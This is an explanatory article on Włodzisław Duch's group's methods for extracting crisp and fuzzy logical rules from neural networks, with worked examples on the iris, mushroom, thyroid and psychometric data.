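# Włodzisław Duch's method for extracting logical rules from neural networks

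## Why Duch's group wanted rules from neural networks

Rule extraction restates what a neural network has learned as short logical rules of the form IF these conditions hold THEN the case belongs to this class. Researchers worked on it through the 1990s, when neural networks had become good at classifying patients, plants or satellite images but gave users no reason for any particular answer. Włodzisław Duch, Rafał Adamczak and Krzysztof Grąbczewski developed one such method in Toruń, Poland, between 1996 and 2001. Its rule sets can be very small. For one well-known collection of mushroom descriptions, four rules separate all the poisonous specimens from the edible ones.

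Duch came to the problem from physics. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a physics degree from Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, a doctorate in quantum chemistry in 1980 and, from 1990, the post of head of the university's Department of Computer Methods. His group there worked on computational intelligence, a loose name for neural networks, fuzzy systems, evolutionary algorithms and other ways of learning from data. The group's fullest account of its rule method is *A new methodology of extraction, optimization and application* (Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski, 2001). The method extracts a first set of rules from neural networks, improves them with a numerical search, and allows for measurement error when it uses the finished rules to classify a new case.

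### What a trained network offers its user

The standard network of the period, and the one the group mostly started from, is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). A case enters it as a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its features: the results of blood tests, say, or the chemical contents of a wine. Each unit in a middle or "hidden" layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a smooth step function that rises from 0 to 1:

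$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each class has an output unit that does the same with the values $h_j$, and the largest output determines the class. Training starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between the outputs and the correct labels.

Everything the network has learned is then stored in its weights and biases, and a user can learn almost nothing by reading them. In a network that classifies wines, for example, alcohol content affects the answer through every hidden unit, and how strongly a unit reacts to it depends on all the other measurements. The weights can also differ from one training run to the next. In *Coloring black boxes*, a paper he first presented in 2003, Duch (2018) trained small networks on 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, each described by 13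 measurements. A network with two hidden units and only 37 weights and biases can separate the varieties perfectly. When he trained a slightly larger network repeatedly, the runs reached similar solutions with significantly different weights, so a user who had made sense of one set would have to start again with the next.

Opacity also causes practical problems. Duch, Setiono and Żurada listed several in their 2004 survey, *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*. A model with about as many parameters as data points easily fits the noise, and irrelevant features may enter the solution unnoticed. Experts can seldom add what they already know. The model's predictions may be quite unreasonable far from the training data, where nobody can check them, and this is a serious matter in medicine, industry or finance.

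### The case for rules, and its limit

The 2001 paper presents rules as an alternative that people can understand. A physician can follow a rule, compare it with existing medical knowledge, and reject it if it is absurd. A good rule may also reveal a relationship in the data that nobody was looking for, because it names only the few features that matter.

Accuracy is another argument for rules. In *Understanding the data*, a talk on the group's results, Duch says that rules are sometimes more accurate than networks because they are easier to keep simple. He is more cautious in *Coloring black boxes*, where the advantage seems to him to be an artefact of labelling patients "healthy" or "sick" when the truth lies on a scale. If that is right, the extra accuracy has more to do with how people labelled the data than with the merits of logic.

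The case for extracting rules holds only when there are few of them. The 2001 paper concedes that a list of several hundred is as opaque as the network it replaces. The group therefore tries crisp rules first, since they are the easiest to read, and moves to fuzzy rules if those fail. If describing the data still takes too many rules, the group gives up on rules and uses another method.

### Crisp rules, fuzzy rules and the boxes they draw

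Rules are stated in words, but measurements are numbers, so every method of this kind needs linguistic variables, which are named ranges of a measurement. For example, "size is small" may mean that the size is below 1. The right range can differ from rule to rule. Duch and colleagues give the example of tyre pressure, where what counts as low for a bicycle is not low for a car. Using the same fixed ranges everywhere also takes a lot of computation, because three ranges for each of ten measurements already give 59,049 combinations to consider.

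In a crisp rule each condition is either true or false. Take a rule with two of them:

$$\text{IF } a_1 \le x_1 \le b_1 \text{ AND } a_2 \le x_2 \le b_2 \text{ THEN class } C$$

On a plot with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the points that satisfy the condition on $x_1$ form a vertical strip, and those that satisfy the condition on $x_2$ form a horizontal one. The AND leaves only their overlap, a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A condition on a third measurement turns the rectangle into a box, and conditions on more measurements give a box in more dimensions. The box has no limits along any measurement that is not in the rule.

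Boxes suit data in which thresholds on single measurements separate the classes, as when a blood value above a certain level indicates a disease. They also suit symbolic features, such as the colour of a mushroom's cap. They do badly where the border between two classes runs diagonally, because boxes can only follow a slanting line in steps, and each step needs another rule. Rules could instead use conditions on weighted sums of measurements. *Extraction of knowledge from data using Computational Intelligence methods*, a tutorial by Duch, Adamczak and colleagues, includes such a rule for iris flowers, which compares a weighted sum of four petal and sepal measurements with a single threshold. The rule is compact, but such a sum, which the 2004 survey calls "mixing apples with oranges", is hard to interpret.

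A fuzzy rule lets its conditions hold to a degree between 0 and 1. Under a crisp rule, a pressure that creeps past the cut-off jumps from "normal" to "high". Under a fuzzy rule it becomes slightly less normal and slightly more high. The usual way to combine conditions is to multiply their degrees, which gives the degree $\mu_R(X)$ to which rule $R$ applies to case $X$. The support for a class is then its share of the total:

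$$p(C_k \mid X) \approx \frac{\sum_{R \text{ for } C_k}\mu_R(X)}{\sum_{\text{all } R}\mu_R(X)}$$

Duch and colleagues caution that these only measure how strongly the rules favour each class and are not true probabilities. Geometrically, the hard box becomes a soft region, often an oval. This removes the jumps but does little for diagonal borders, which the survey suggests may be the more important problem.

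Anyone who extracts rules from a network also has to report their fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is how often they give the correct answer. If a network mislabels 5 cases in 100 and its extracted rules get all 100 right, the rules have 100% accuracy and 95% fidelity. Duch's group cared mostly about accuracy, so its rules don't necessarily explain the network's answers.

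### Reading single units or questioning the whole network

Earlier researchers had tried two approaches. One was to turn each hidden unit of the network into one or more rules. As the 2004 survey describes it, Towell and Shavlik's Subset algorithm starts with the inputs that have the largest weights. If one of them is enough to activate the unit regardless of the other inputs, it becomes a rule. The algorithm then tests pairs of inputs, then larger groups.

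Finding rules is hard because there are so many candidates. Each yes-or-no feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or not appear at all, so $n$ features allow $3^n$ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. Towell and Shavlik therefore also used rules of the form "at least $M$ of these $N$ conditions hold", which a unit that sums its inputs can easily represent. "At least two of these four" replaces six separate AND rules. To find such rules, they grouped similar weights, replaced the weights in each group with their average and dropped the groups that made no difference.

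The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun objected to the unit-by-unit approach as a general solution. It works well when each unit has few connections and is either on or off, but an ordinary trained MLP may not have such units, and researchers often needed special training procedures or architectures to produce them.

His own method belongs to the other approach, which treats the network as a whole and studies how its outputs depend on its inputs. Thrun's procedure assigns each input an interval of values and uses linear programming to work out which outputs are possible within those intervals. It handles continuous measurements and any network whose step functions only rise, but according to the survey it tends to produce too many rules, each too narrow. Saito and Nakano kept their search short by considering only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training data, but some of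 their rules were too general. Gallant checked every possible value of the inputs left out of a rule, which made the rules correct but often too specific.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN took the idea of querying the network furthest. It creates new cases by perturbing the training data, uses the network to label them, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) from the enlarged set. The network can label any number of cases, so the deeper branches do not run short of data. Duch and colleagues credit such trees with the best fidelity.

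The Toruń group's main procedure, C-MLP2LN, still works with single units, but it addresses Thrun's objection by forcing the weights to 0, +1 or −1 during training, so that the finished network can be read as logic.

### The mushroom rules

The mushroom data are an example of how well a few crisp rules can work. They describe samples from 23 species. In *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks*, Duch counts 8,124 cases, of which 4,208 are edible and 3,916 are poisonous or not recommended. Each case has 22 attributes, such as odour, cap colour and habitat. Each attribute has up to 12 possible values, and together they are equivalent to 118 yes-or-no features. According to the mushroom guide from which the data were drawn, no simple rule for edibility exists.

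In his talk Duch presents four rules for recognising the poisonous ones. Any mushroom that none of the rules catches counts as edible.

| Rule added: the mushroom is poisonous if | Errors left | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| its odour is anything other than almond, anise or none | 120 | 98.52% |
| its spore print is green | 48 | 99.41% |
| it has no odour, its stalk is scaly below the ring, and the stalk above the ring is not brown | 8 | 99.90% |
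| it grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 | 100% |

Just one of the 22 attributes is enough to classify nearly all the mushrooms correctly, whereas calling every mushroom edible would be right only 51.8% of the time. Six attributes are enough to classify them all correctly.

The odour rule's 120 errors must all be poisonous mushrooms that it classifies as edible, because each added rule only moves mushrooms from "edible" to "poisonous" and the full set makes no mistakes. The odour rule therefore misses about 3% of the poisonous mushrooms, so its 98.52% accuracy is not high enough for deciding which ones are safe to eat.

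These figures are also reclassification accuracies, meaning the group measured them on the same data from which it made the rules. The first two rules still look reliable, since Duch reports finding them even from a tenth of the data. The last two are less certain, because he gives replacements for both that combine narrow gills with either the stalk surface above the ring or clustered growth. The new set needs only five attributes. The data therefore fit more than one explanation, at least for the rare cases.

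### From the first papers to the 2004 survey

Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski had the main idea by 1996. In *Extraction of logical rules from training data using backpropagation networks*, they pushed weights towards 0 or ±1 and produced the most general rules first, then used later units to catch exceptions. Their three rules for the iris flowers were 98.7% accurate. In *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks* (1997), they reached the same accuracy with two rules, and reported the odour rule for mushrooms along with three more that completed the classification. In *A hybrid method for extraction of logical rules from data* (1998), Duch, Adamczak and colleagues used the network to select the relevant features and draft the rules, then fine-tuned them with a separate search. The 2001 paper built on this approach and added the treatment of uncertain measurements.

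By the 2004 survey that Duch wrote with Rudy Setiono and Jacek Żurada, rules had become one of several ways to understand data. The three cite cognitive psychology experiments suggesting that people seldom sort natural objects by logical definitions. Instead, the experiments suggest, people remember examples, form prototypes from them and judge new objects by similarity.

That suggests another kind of rule: IF a case is close enough to prototype $P$ THEN it belongs to $P$'s class. In the group's tutorial example, whoever is most like Superman joins the Super-league. Prototype rules include crisp rules as a special case. If distance is the largest difference on any single feature, the cases within a given distance of the prototype fill a box centred on it, which is the kind of region a crisp rule describes. With ordinary straight-line distance, the region is a sphere or an ellipsoid.

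The survey's remaining route is visualization, and *Coloring black boxes* is an example from Duch's own work. It draws what a network does with each case, leaving the network untouched. A network for $K$ classes gives $K$ outputs $o_1, \dots, o_K$, each between 0 and 1. Duch assigns every class to a corner $v_j$ of a regular polygon with centre $S$, and his projection amounts to placing each case at

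$$S + \sum_j o_j\,(v_j - S)$$

A case that the network assigns firmly to one class appears at that class's corner. A case that activates no output appears at the centre, and one that the network assigns partly to two classes appears between their corners. The picture loses information, because with three classes a case that fully activates all three outputs also appears at the centre, on top of the cases that activate none.

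On the wine data, the drawings showed differences between networks that error counts missed. Two networks classified every training wine correctly, but one did significantly worse on new wines. Its drawing showed a few isolated training wines, and the errors occurred near them. Duch also made small random changes to the measurements and watched where the points moved. In a network trained without a penalty on large weights, the original wines had collapsed onto the three corners, but some of the altered ones moved towards the centre, into regions where the network did not assign them to any variety. With a suitable penalty, the points formed loose clusters around the right corners, and the network's classifications were less confident where two varieties are similar.

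A user can see from a drawing like this which cases to distrust, but not which measurements are responsible. Rules specify the measurements, but Duch holds that they always distort a network's mapping, because they replace its smooth borders with those of boxes or ellipsoids. He mentions converting the network itself into a simpler structure that performs logical functions as an alternative.

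## Extracting the rules, step by step

Rule extraction starts before training, with the choice of linguistic variables, because good training cannot make up for a badly placed cut-off.

### Choosing the ranges

The Iris data, the group's usual teaching example, shows how much depends on this choice. It gives the length and width in centimetres of the sepals and petals of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species (setosa, versicolor and virginica). The simplest approach divides the range of every measurement into equal parts, and Duch and colleagues compared different numbers of parts in the 2004 survey. With two parts, 13 setosa flowers get the same description as flowers of other species, so no rule can tell them apart. With four parts, the same happens to 16 versicolor flowers. With three parts, it happens to only three flowers, and rules can still reach 98% accuracy.

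Nothing about irises favours dividing each measurement into thirds, and the survey attributes the good result to luck. It also warns that the Iris data make methods that always use three ranges look better than they are. One such method, a neurofuzzy system called ReFuNN, described the flowers with nine rules and 26 conditions. With five ranges per measurement, it needed 104 rules and 368 conditions, too many to be readable.

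Histograms are a better guide. For each measurement, the user counts how many flowers of each species fall into each narrow bin, smooths the counts a little, and puts a cut-off wherever the most common species changes. For instance, virginica becomes more common than versicolor at a petal length of about 4.93 cm. The method fails when the classes overlap strongly, as they do for both sepal measurements.

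Histograms also produce one set of ranges for all rules, which may not suit every rule. Suppose one rule applies when $x_1$ is between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ is small, and another applies when $x_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ is large. Two rules are enough if each can have its own ranges. But if they must share fixed ranges that do not overlap, the user has to cut $x_1$ at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which splits the first rule into three.

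The group's network can learn such ranges during training by means of linguistic units, or L-units. An L-unit combines two ordinary units that receive the same measurement $x$, and subtracts one output from the other:

$$L(x) = \sigma\big(T(x-b)\big) - \sigma\big(T(x-b')\big), \qquad b < b'$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smooth step function and $T$ is its slope. The first step rises at $b$ and the second cancels it at $b'$, leaving a window between the two. All the weights inside an L-unit are fixed at 0, +1 or −1. Duch notes in an outline of the group's methods that only the biases adapt, so training moves only the edges of the window. For example, a petal of 3.7 cm is in the middle of a window from 2.5 to 4.9 cm. With a slope of 1, the output for this petal is only 0.54, and it changes gradually with petal length. With a slope of 10, the output is almost exactly 1, and the window is close to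 a crisp range. Other choices of sign give the outside of a range, or a range with only one edge.

A third source of ranges is the separability of split value (SSV), a score for possible cut-offs. A good cut-off puts cases from different classes on opposite sides and keeps cases from the same class together. If a cut-off $s$ leaves $L_c$ cases of class $c$ on the left and $R_c$ on the right, and $R$ is the total on the right, then

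$$\mathrm{SSV}(s) = 2\sum_c L_c\,(R-R_c) - \sum_c \min(L_c, R_c)$$

The first sum counts the pairs of cases from different classes that the cut-off separates. The second is a penalty for splitting a class. On the Iris data, a petal-length cut-off between setosa and the other two species separates 50 × 100 = 5,000 pairs and splits no class, so it scores 10,000. A cut-off through the middle of versicolor separates 50 setosa from 75 other flowers and 25 versicolor from 50 virginica, which is also 5,000 pairs. But it splits versicolor into two groups of 25, so the penalty lowers its score to 9,975.

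SSV also works for symbolic features, where a "cut" divides the possible values into two sets, such as almond, anise or no odour in one set and all other odours in the other. It gives the same ranges for every rule when applied to one measurement at a time. If the user lets each cut-off depend on the cuts already made, the ranges can differ from rule to rule.

### A cost function that favours logic

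With linguistic variables as inputs, the network still has to learn which of them matter. C-MLP2LN, short for constructive MLP-to-logical-network, does this by changing what training minimizes. Duch and colleagues give the cost function in the 2001 paper as

$$E(W) = \tfrac12\sum_p\sum_k\big(Y_k^{(p)} - A_k^{(p)}\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,(W_{ij}-1)^2\,(W_{ij}+1)^2$$

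The first term is the usual squared error between the network's output $A$ and the correct answer $Y$, summed over training cases $p$ and classes $k$. The term with $\lambda_1$ is a shrinking penalty on every non-zero weight, so a weight stays non-zero only if it reduces the error by enough to offset the penalty. The term with $\lambda_2$ is an integer penalty, which is zero only when every weight is exactly 0, +1 or −1. A weight of 0 then means that the input is irrelevant, +1 that it counts in favour of the class, and −1 that it counts against it.

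Training adjusts each weight $W$ against the slope of the cost. The integer penalty contributes

$$\lambda_2\,W\,(W^2-1)(3W^2-1)$$

to that slope. This is zero at 0 and ±1, and also at $\pm 1/\sqrt3$, or about ±0.58. For a weight between 0 and 0.58 the expression is positive, so the penalty alone reduces the weight towards 0. Between 0.58 and 1 it is negative and the weight grows towards 1, while a weight above 1 shrinks back to it. Negative weights behave in the same way with the signs reversed. The points at ±0.58 are therefore watersheds, where the penalty on a weight peaks at about $0.074\lambda_2$. The squared error can still carry a weight across, but only if the improvement is worth more than the climb.

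This is why the shrinking penalty has to come before the integer penalty. Nearly all the random starting weights are below 0.58 in size, and a strong integer penalty applied early would push them to zero before the network had learned anything. At the end of training, the shrinking penalty becomes a problem because small weights keep each unit on the gently sloping part of its step function. This blurs the borders between classes, which logical rules need to be sharp.

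### Training one unit at a time

The group also has a version of the method, MLP2LN, that simplifies a network someone has already trained. When the aim is to find rules in data, though, the survey recommends building the network from nothing, which is faster and usually more accurate. The user works on one class at a time:

1. Create a single hidden unit for the class and train it with a small $\lambda_1$, with $\lambda_2$ at 0 and with a gentle slope.
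2. When the error stops falling, multiply $\lambda_1$ by ten, steepen the slope and train again. Repeat until the error jumps, then return to a value of $\lambda_1$ that the unit can tolerate.
3. Delete all weights smaller than 0.1 in size.
4. Set $\lambda_1$ to 0 and switch on $\lambda_2$. Raise $\lambda_2$ and the slope slowly until every remaining weight lies within 0.05 of 0, +1 or −1.
5. Round the weights and set the slope to about 1,000, which turns the unit into an on–off switch.
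6. Work out which combinations of inputs switch the unit on, and write them down as rules.
7. Freeze the unit, add another and train it in the same way on the remaining cases.

If one new unit learns too slowly, the user trains two together. The procedure ends when the rules classify every training case correctly, or when the number of rules starts to rise steeply. A new rule that correctly classifies only one more case is a sign of overfitting, because it probably describes that case rather than the class.

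The most general rules come first because the first unit sees all the data. *Hybrid neural-global minimization method of logical rule extraction* (Duch, Adamczak and colleagues, 1999) describes the rules as "of increasing specificity". When a rule is too general, a later unit cancels that rule's answer for the exceptions through a connection to the output with a weight of −1.

A single unit can learn to classify all 8,124 mushrooms correctly, but its many non-zero weights make it hard to interpret. A large penalty coefficient $\lambda_1$ leaves only the odour rule, while a smaller one lets the same unit also learn the green spore print rule. A second unit, trained on the 48 mushrooms still misclassified, supplies the last two rules. The group's criterion gave no reason to stop earlier, because two rules for 48 mushrooms is far fewer than one rule per mushroom.

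Training alone cannot produce the steep slope in step 5. As the step function gets steeper, it becomes flat almost everywhere, and only cases very close to a cut-off still affect the weights. In the limit no case does, and learning stops. The group therefore stops training when progress slows, reads off the rules, and then adjusts their ranges with a separate search.

The survey also describes a training method that doesn't use gradients. It starts with all weights at zero and tries raising or lowering each weight and bias by a fixed amount. It picks out the most promising changes, tests them in pairs or larger groups, and applies the best combination. When no change helps, it halves the amount and repeats the search. This works even with perfectly sharp step functions, although trying so many combinations can take a lot of computation.

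### From weights to rules: the iris flowers

For the Iris data, the group used three ranges per measurement, taken from the histograms. Four measurements then give 12 inputs, such as "petal length is small". One unit per species was enough. After about 1,000 passes through the data, all weights were within 0.05 of 0 or ±1, and every weight from the sepal measurements was 0. The petal weights that remained were these:

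| Unit | Inputs with weight +1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | petal length small, petal width small | 1 |
| Versicolor | petal length medium, petal width medium | 2 |
| Virginica | petal length large, petal width large | 1 |

A unit switches on when its weighted sum reaches the threshold. If an input is 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it does not, a threshold of 1 means that either condition is enough, and a threshold of 2 means that both must hold. The three units therefore become three rules:

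- IF petal length is small OR petal width is small THEN setosa
- IF petal length is medium AND petal width is medium THEN versicolor
- IF petal length is large OR petal width is large THEN virginica

The rules classify 147 of the 150 flowers correctly. The three errors are the versicolor flowers that fall in the same ranges as virginica flowers, so no rules using those ranges could do better. Duch gives an even shorter version in his lecture notes, which makes the same three errors. In that version, a flower with small petal length is setosa, one with large petal length or width is virginica, and any other is versicolor.

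However, the inputs and threshold in the published account are inconsistent. The preprint of the 2001 paper describes the inputs as +1 and −1, not 1 and 0, and the 2004 survey repeats this. With that coding, two inputs add up to 2 if both conditions hold, 0 if one does and −2 if neither does, so a threshold of 1 would require both conditions and turn the ORs into ANDs. For example, one virginica in the data has a petal 4.5 cm long (medium) and 1.7 cm wide (large). With inputs of 0 and 1, its sum is 1 and the virginica unit recognizes it, but with inputs of ±1, its sum is 0 and the unit misses it. The published rules are right, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper has to use either inputs of 0 and 1 or a threshold of 0 for the two OR rules.

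The strength of the penalties determines how detailed the rules are. According to Duch, only petal length remains in the network with the strongest penalties. The survey reports that this measurement classifies all but seven flowers correctly once the cut-offs are adjusted. With no shrinking penalty and only a weak integer penalty, more weights remain and the rules become longer. They are also harder to read off, because the user has to search through the combinations of inputs that could switch each unit on. Two measurements with three ranges each give nine combinations to check, and all four measurements give 81. The extra work doesn't improve accuracy here, because the short rules already reach the 98% limit.

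That limit disappears once the ranges are free to move, but more detailed rules still improve accuracy very little. When Duch and colleagues weakened the penalties further, they could replace one rule with four new ones. The new set had 11 conditions on three measurements and classified one more flower correctly. They treat this as a clear case of overfitting.

### Rules from regions, and rules without a network

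C-MLP2LN needs some supervision, because the user has to watch the error and try a few penalty strengths. Feature Space Mapping (FSM), the group's other network, avoids the step from weights to logic altogether. Each of its units covers one region of the data, and its output is a product with one factor per measurement:

$$g(X) = \prod_i g_i(x_i)$$

Each factor can be a window like that of an L-unit. A unit then responds strongly only when every measurement falls inside its window, so the user can read each unit directly as a rule that joins its own ranges with AND.

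A decision tree or a clustering method places the first units, often well enough that their ranges are reasonable before training. Training then moves and resizes the windows to fit the data. The unit with the largest average output covers the most cases and corresponds to the most general rule. If a window includes every value in the data, its condition is always true and the user can drop it. The group removes units that cover only a few cases and adds new ones where the others leave gaps. As in an L-unit, steeper slopes turn the soft windows into hard ones, so the same network can produce fuzzy or crisp rules.

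SSV needs no neural network. The user finds the cut-off with the highest score, divides the data there, and repeats the search on each part. The result is a decision tree, and each path from its root to a final class is a rule. Always taking the best cut may lead to a poor tree, so the group keeps several partial trees, usually ten, and chooses among them at the end. If no two identical cases have different labels, the tree can classify all its training data correctly, which makes overfitting easy. The group therefore prunes branches and uses cross-validation to decide how many. The five-attribute version of the mushroom rules, the simplest description the group found of its best-known example, came from such a tree.

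One weakness of decision trees is that small changes to the data can produce quite different trees. Duch and colleagues consider this useful for understanding the data. They grow many trees and look for rules that recur, or offer an expert several rule sets of similar accuracy to choose from.

Duch compared FSM and SSV on the NASA Shuttle data, which contain 43,500 training cases and 14,500 test cases, with nine measurements and seven classes. FSM produced 15 rules that were 99.81% accurate on the test cases after their ranges were adjusted. SSV produced 32 rules but made only one error, about 27 fewer than FSM. Both were more accurate than an ordinary MLP, which reached 99.57%.

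SSV is a good first choice for tables that are large or mix numbers with symbols, because it is fast and has no penalties to tune. FSM is a better choice when the cases form clusters or crisp rules prove too coarse, because its windows can stay soft. C-MLP2LN needs more supervision, which is worthwhile when the user wants the shortest possible description and will accept some loss of accuracy.

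## Optimizing, applying and testing the rules

The first rules need refining, whichever method produces them. Some conditions make no difference, some rules cover only cases that a more general rule already covers, and the cut-offs still have the values set by a histogram or an unfinished training run. Duch and colleagues remove the redundant parts with a small logic program and then adjust the cut-offs by numerical search. The improved cut-offs can also serve as linguistic variables for another extraction, and the rules usually stabilize after two or three rounds.

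### Trading errors for rejections

The search needs a score to minimize. Duch's group uses

$$E = \gamma\,N_{\text{wrong}} - N_{\text{correct}}$$

where $N_{\text{wrong}}$ and $N_{\text{correct}}$ count the training cases that the rules get wrong and right. A case that no rule covers adds to neither count. This is rejection: the rules give no answer, and a doctor, say, could order more tests. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the number of correct answers the user would give up to avoid one error. When it is small, guessing is cheap and the rules cover nearly everything. As it grows, the ranges shrink until the doubtful cases fall outside them.

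For the Iris flowers, Duch (2010), in *Logical rules extracted from data*, gives the rules at two points on this scale (all sizes in centimetres):

| Species | Rules with 3 errors and no rejections | Rules with no errors and 11 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | petal length below 2.9 | petal length below 2.9 |
| Virginica | length above 4.95 or width above 1.65 | length above 5.25 or width above 1.85 |
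| Versicolor | length 2.9 to 4.95 and width 0.9 to 1.65 | length 2.9 to 4.9 and width below 1.7 |

The cost function equals $3\gamma - 147$ for the first set and $-139$ for the second. The second is lower when $\gamma$ exceeds 8/3, so a user should prefer it if one error is worse than losing about 2.7 correct answers. The second set rejects 11 flowers, eight virginica and three versicolor, from the zone where the two species overlap. A user who must have an answer for these flowers can apply the looser rules, but Duch and colleagues consider the result unreliable there. The strict rules are error-free only on the 150 flowers from which the group made them.

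The same approach works when some errors matter more than others. A second coefficient can penalize a missed illness more heavily than a false alarm, and the search then moves the cut-offs accordingly.

### Brittle boundaries

Two cut-offs can produce the same number of classification errors even though one is more sensitive to measurement error. The longest setosa petal in the Iris data is 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of the other species is 3.0 cm, so every cut-off between them separates setosa perfectly. With a cut-off of 2.9 cm, however, underestimating that 3.0 cm versicolor petal by 2 mm would misclassify it as setosa. With a cut-off of 2.5 cm, which the group's simplest rules use, the petal would be misclassified only if it were underestimated by more than 5 mm.

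Duch and colleagues call rules brittle when their boundaries lie close to the data. One remedy is to find the region within which all the cut-offs can move without changing the number of errors, and put them in the middle of it. Another is to add random noise to the training data, which penalizes any boundary with cases close to it. The group prefers a third remedy, which also changes the information users get from the rules about a new case.

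### Probabilities from uncertain measurements

A crisp rule treats a petal width of 1.66 cm as certainly above 1.65, although nobody measures petals that precisely. In their talk, Duch, Jankowski and colleagues, in *Optimization and interpretation of rule-based classifiers*, warn that this can make crisp rules misleading. They therefore replace each measured value $x$ with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on $x$ with standard deviation $s$, the uncertainty of the measurement. The probability that the true value lies between $a$ and $b$ is then

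$$P(a,b) = \Phi\Big(\frac{x-a}{s}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{x-b}{s}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

Take a flower with a petal 4.9 cm long and 1.7 cm wide, and an uncertainty of 0.1 cm in both measurements. The looser virginica rule requires a length above 4.95 or a width above 1.65. The measured length is half a standard deviation below its cut-off, so the probability that the true length is above it is 0.31. The width is half a standard deviation above its own cut-off, which gives 0.69. The rule fails only if both conditions fail, so its probability is

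$$1 - (1-0.31)(1-0.69) \approx 0.79$$

The crisp rule gives virginica with certainty, because the width alone satisfies it. With the uncertainty included, versicolor keeps a probability of 0.21.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent. Duch and colleagues acknowledge that features usually aren't. When two features in a rule are strongly dependent, they advise dropping one and readjusting the other. How much this matters depends partly on the measurement errors. If a badly placed ruler shifted length and width by the same amount, the probability in this example would be 0.69 instead of 0.79. Adding the probabilities of overlapping rules would also count some outcomes twice, so for two rules the user has to subtract the probability that both hold.

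Even then, 0.79 is the probability that the flower's true measurements satisfy the rule. It would also be the probability that the flower is a virginica if the rule were always right, but the two species overlap near this border.

The Gaussian formula also connects crisp rules with the soft windows that the network learned. The function $\Phi(z)$ differs from the smooth step function $\sigma(1.7z)$ by less than 2 percentage points, so an L-unit with slope $T$ behaves almost like a crisp range applied to a measurement with an uncertainty of $1.7/T$. A slope of 10 corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.17 cm. In this sense, a crisp rule combined with measurement error acts as a fuzzy rule, and the user can still read it in its crisp form.

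Probabilities also make the optimization easier because their sums change smoothly, so ordinary gradient methods work. Error counts jump when a cut-off passes a case, so minimizing them requires slow methods such as simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts ones that increase the error. The group starts with a large uncertainty, which pushes boundaries away from the data, and then reduces it in steps. By the end the answers are almost crisp again, but the boundaries stay in the gaps between classes. When the true uncertainty is unknown, the group sets it to a fixed percentage of each feature's range, choosing the percentage that works best on the training data.

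### Results on separate test data

The most convincing results come from data with a separate test set. The hypothyroid data have 3,772 patient records from one year for training and 3,428 from the next for testing. Each record has 21 attributes, including hormone levels, and the task is to recognize two kinds of underactive thyroid. C-MLP2LN's initial rules were 99.07% accurate on the test records, and optimizing the cut-offs raised this to 99.36%, or 22 errors. Classifying everyone as healthy would be 92.7% accurate, and the best neural networks reached about 98.5%. On the training records, all four remaining errors were healthy people whom the rules classified as ill, which is the safer mistake for a screening test.

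The rules made less than half as many errors as the networks. But the decision tree program CART, which doesn't use a neural network, also reached 99.36% accuracy. Sharp thresholds seem to suit the thyroid data, regardless of the method used to find them.

The NASA Shuttle results suggest the same. A decision tree program called NewID roughly equalled the 99.99% test accuracy of the SSV rules. The 2004 survey gives the number of these rules as 17 instead of 32. In Statlog, a large comparison of classification methods, NewID was not among the best three on any of the other 22 datasets, so a near-perfect score here is weak evidence of a generally strong method. An optimized set of 17 FSM rules illustrates rejection, leaving nine test cases unclassified and making no errors on the rest. With a very small measurement uncertainty (0.05%), only three cases remained unclassified, but the rules made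 one error, on a case to which they gave a probability close to 50%.

Crisp rules did badly on a dataset of hepatobiliary disorders. The data cover 536 patients at a Tokyo hospital, each with one of four liver or gallbladder conditions, described by nine biochemical tests and the patient's sex. C-MLP2LN needed 49 rules, which were 83.5% accurate on the 373 training patients but only 63.2% accurate on the 163 test patients. Optimization hardly helped. FSM reached about 76% with more than 100 fuzzy units, too many to read. The best result, 83.4%, came from a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patients.

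That comparison may make the nearest-neighbour method look better than it is. Duch and colleagues found 26 identical pairs of records in the training data and many more that were nearly identical, and they suspect a high degree of randomness of the kind that repeated tests on one patient would produce. If such pairs were split between the training and test sets, a nearest-neighbour method could classify a test record correctly by matching it to the same patient's training record. Even without the comparison, the rules' 20-point drop from training to test data is a poor result. For such data, the group advises classifying only the clear cases and narrowing the others down to two possible diagnoses.

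Small differences between methods deserve little weight. According to *Statlog Datasets*, Nicolaus Copernicus University's web page of collected results, many of the results are single numbers with no standard deviation.

Rules can also be accurate but too long. In the second of the artificial MONK problems, an object belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have their first value. C-MLP2LN classified every case correctly, but needed 16 rules, 8 exceptions and 132 elementary conditions to express this simple definition. Plain IF–THEN rules cannot express a count directly, so they have to list the combinations.

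### The psychometric application

The group's most ambitious application began with psychologists who wanted help with questionnaires. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) has 550 questions, and clinicians usually interpret the answers using 14 summary scores, called scales. Four scales check how willingly and consistently the person answered, and the others measure tendencies such as depression, hysteria or paranoia. The university's psychological clinic in Toruń supplied results from 1,027 women in 27 diagnostic classes and 1,167 men in 28.

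Duch and colleagues made rules with FSM and with C4.5, a widely used decision tree program, and compared them with the psychologists' diagnoses:

| Data | Method | Rules | Agreement, crisp | Agreement with measurement uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | C4.5 | 55 | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Women | FSM | 69 | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| Men | C4.5 | 61 | 92.5% | 93.1% |
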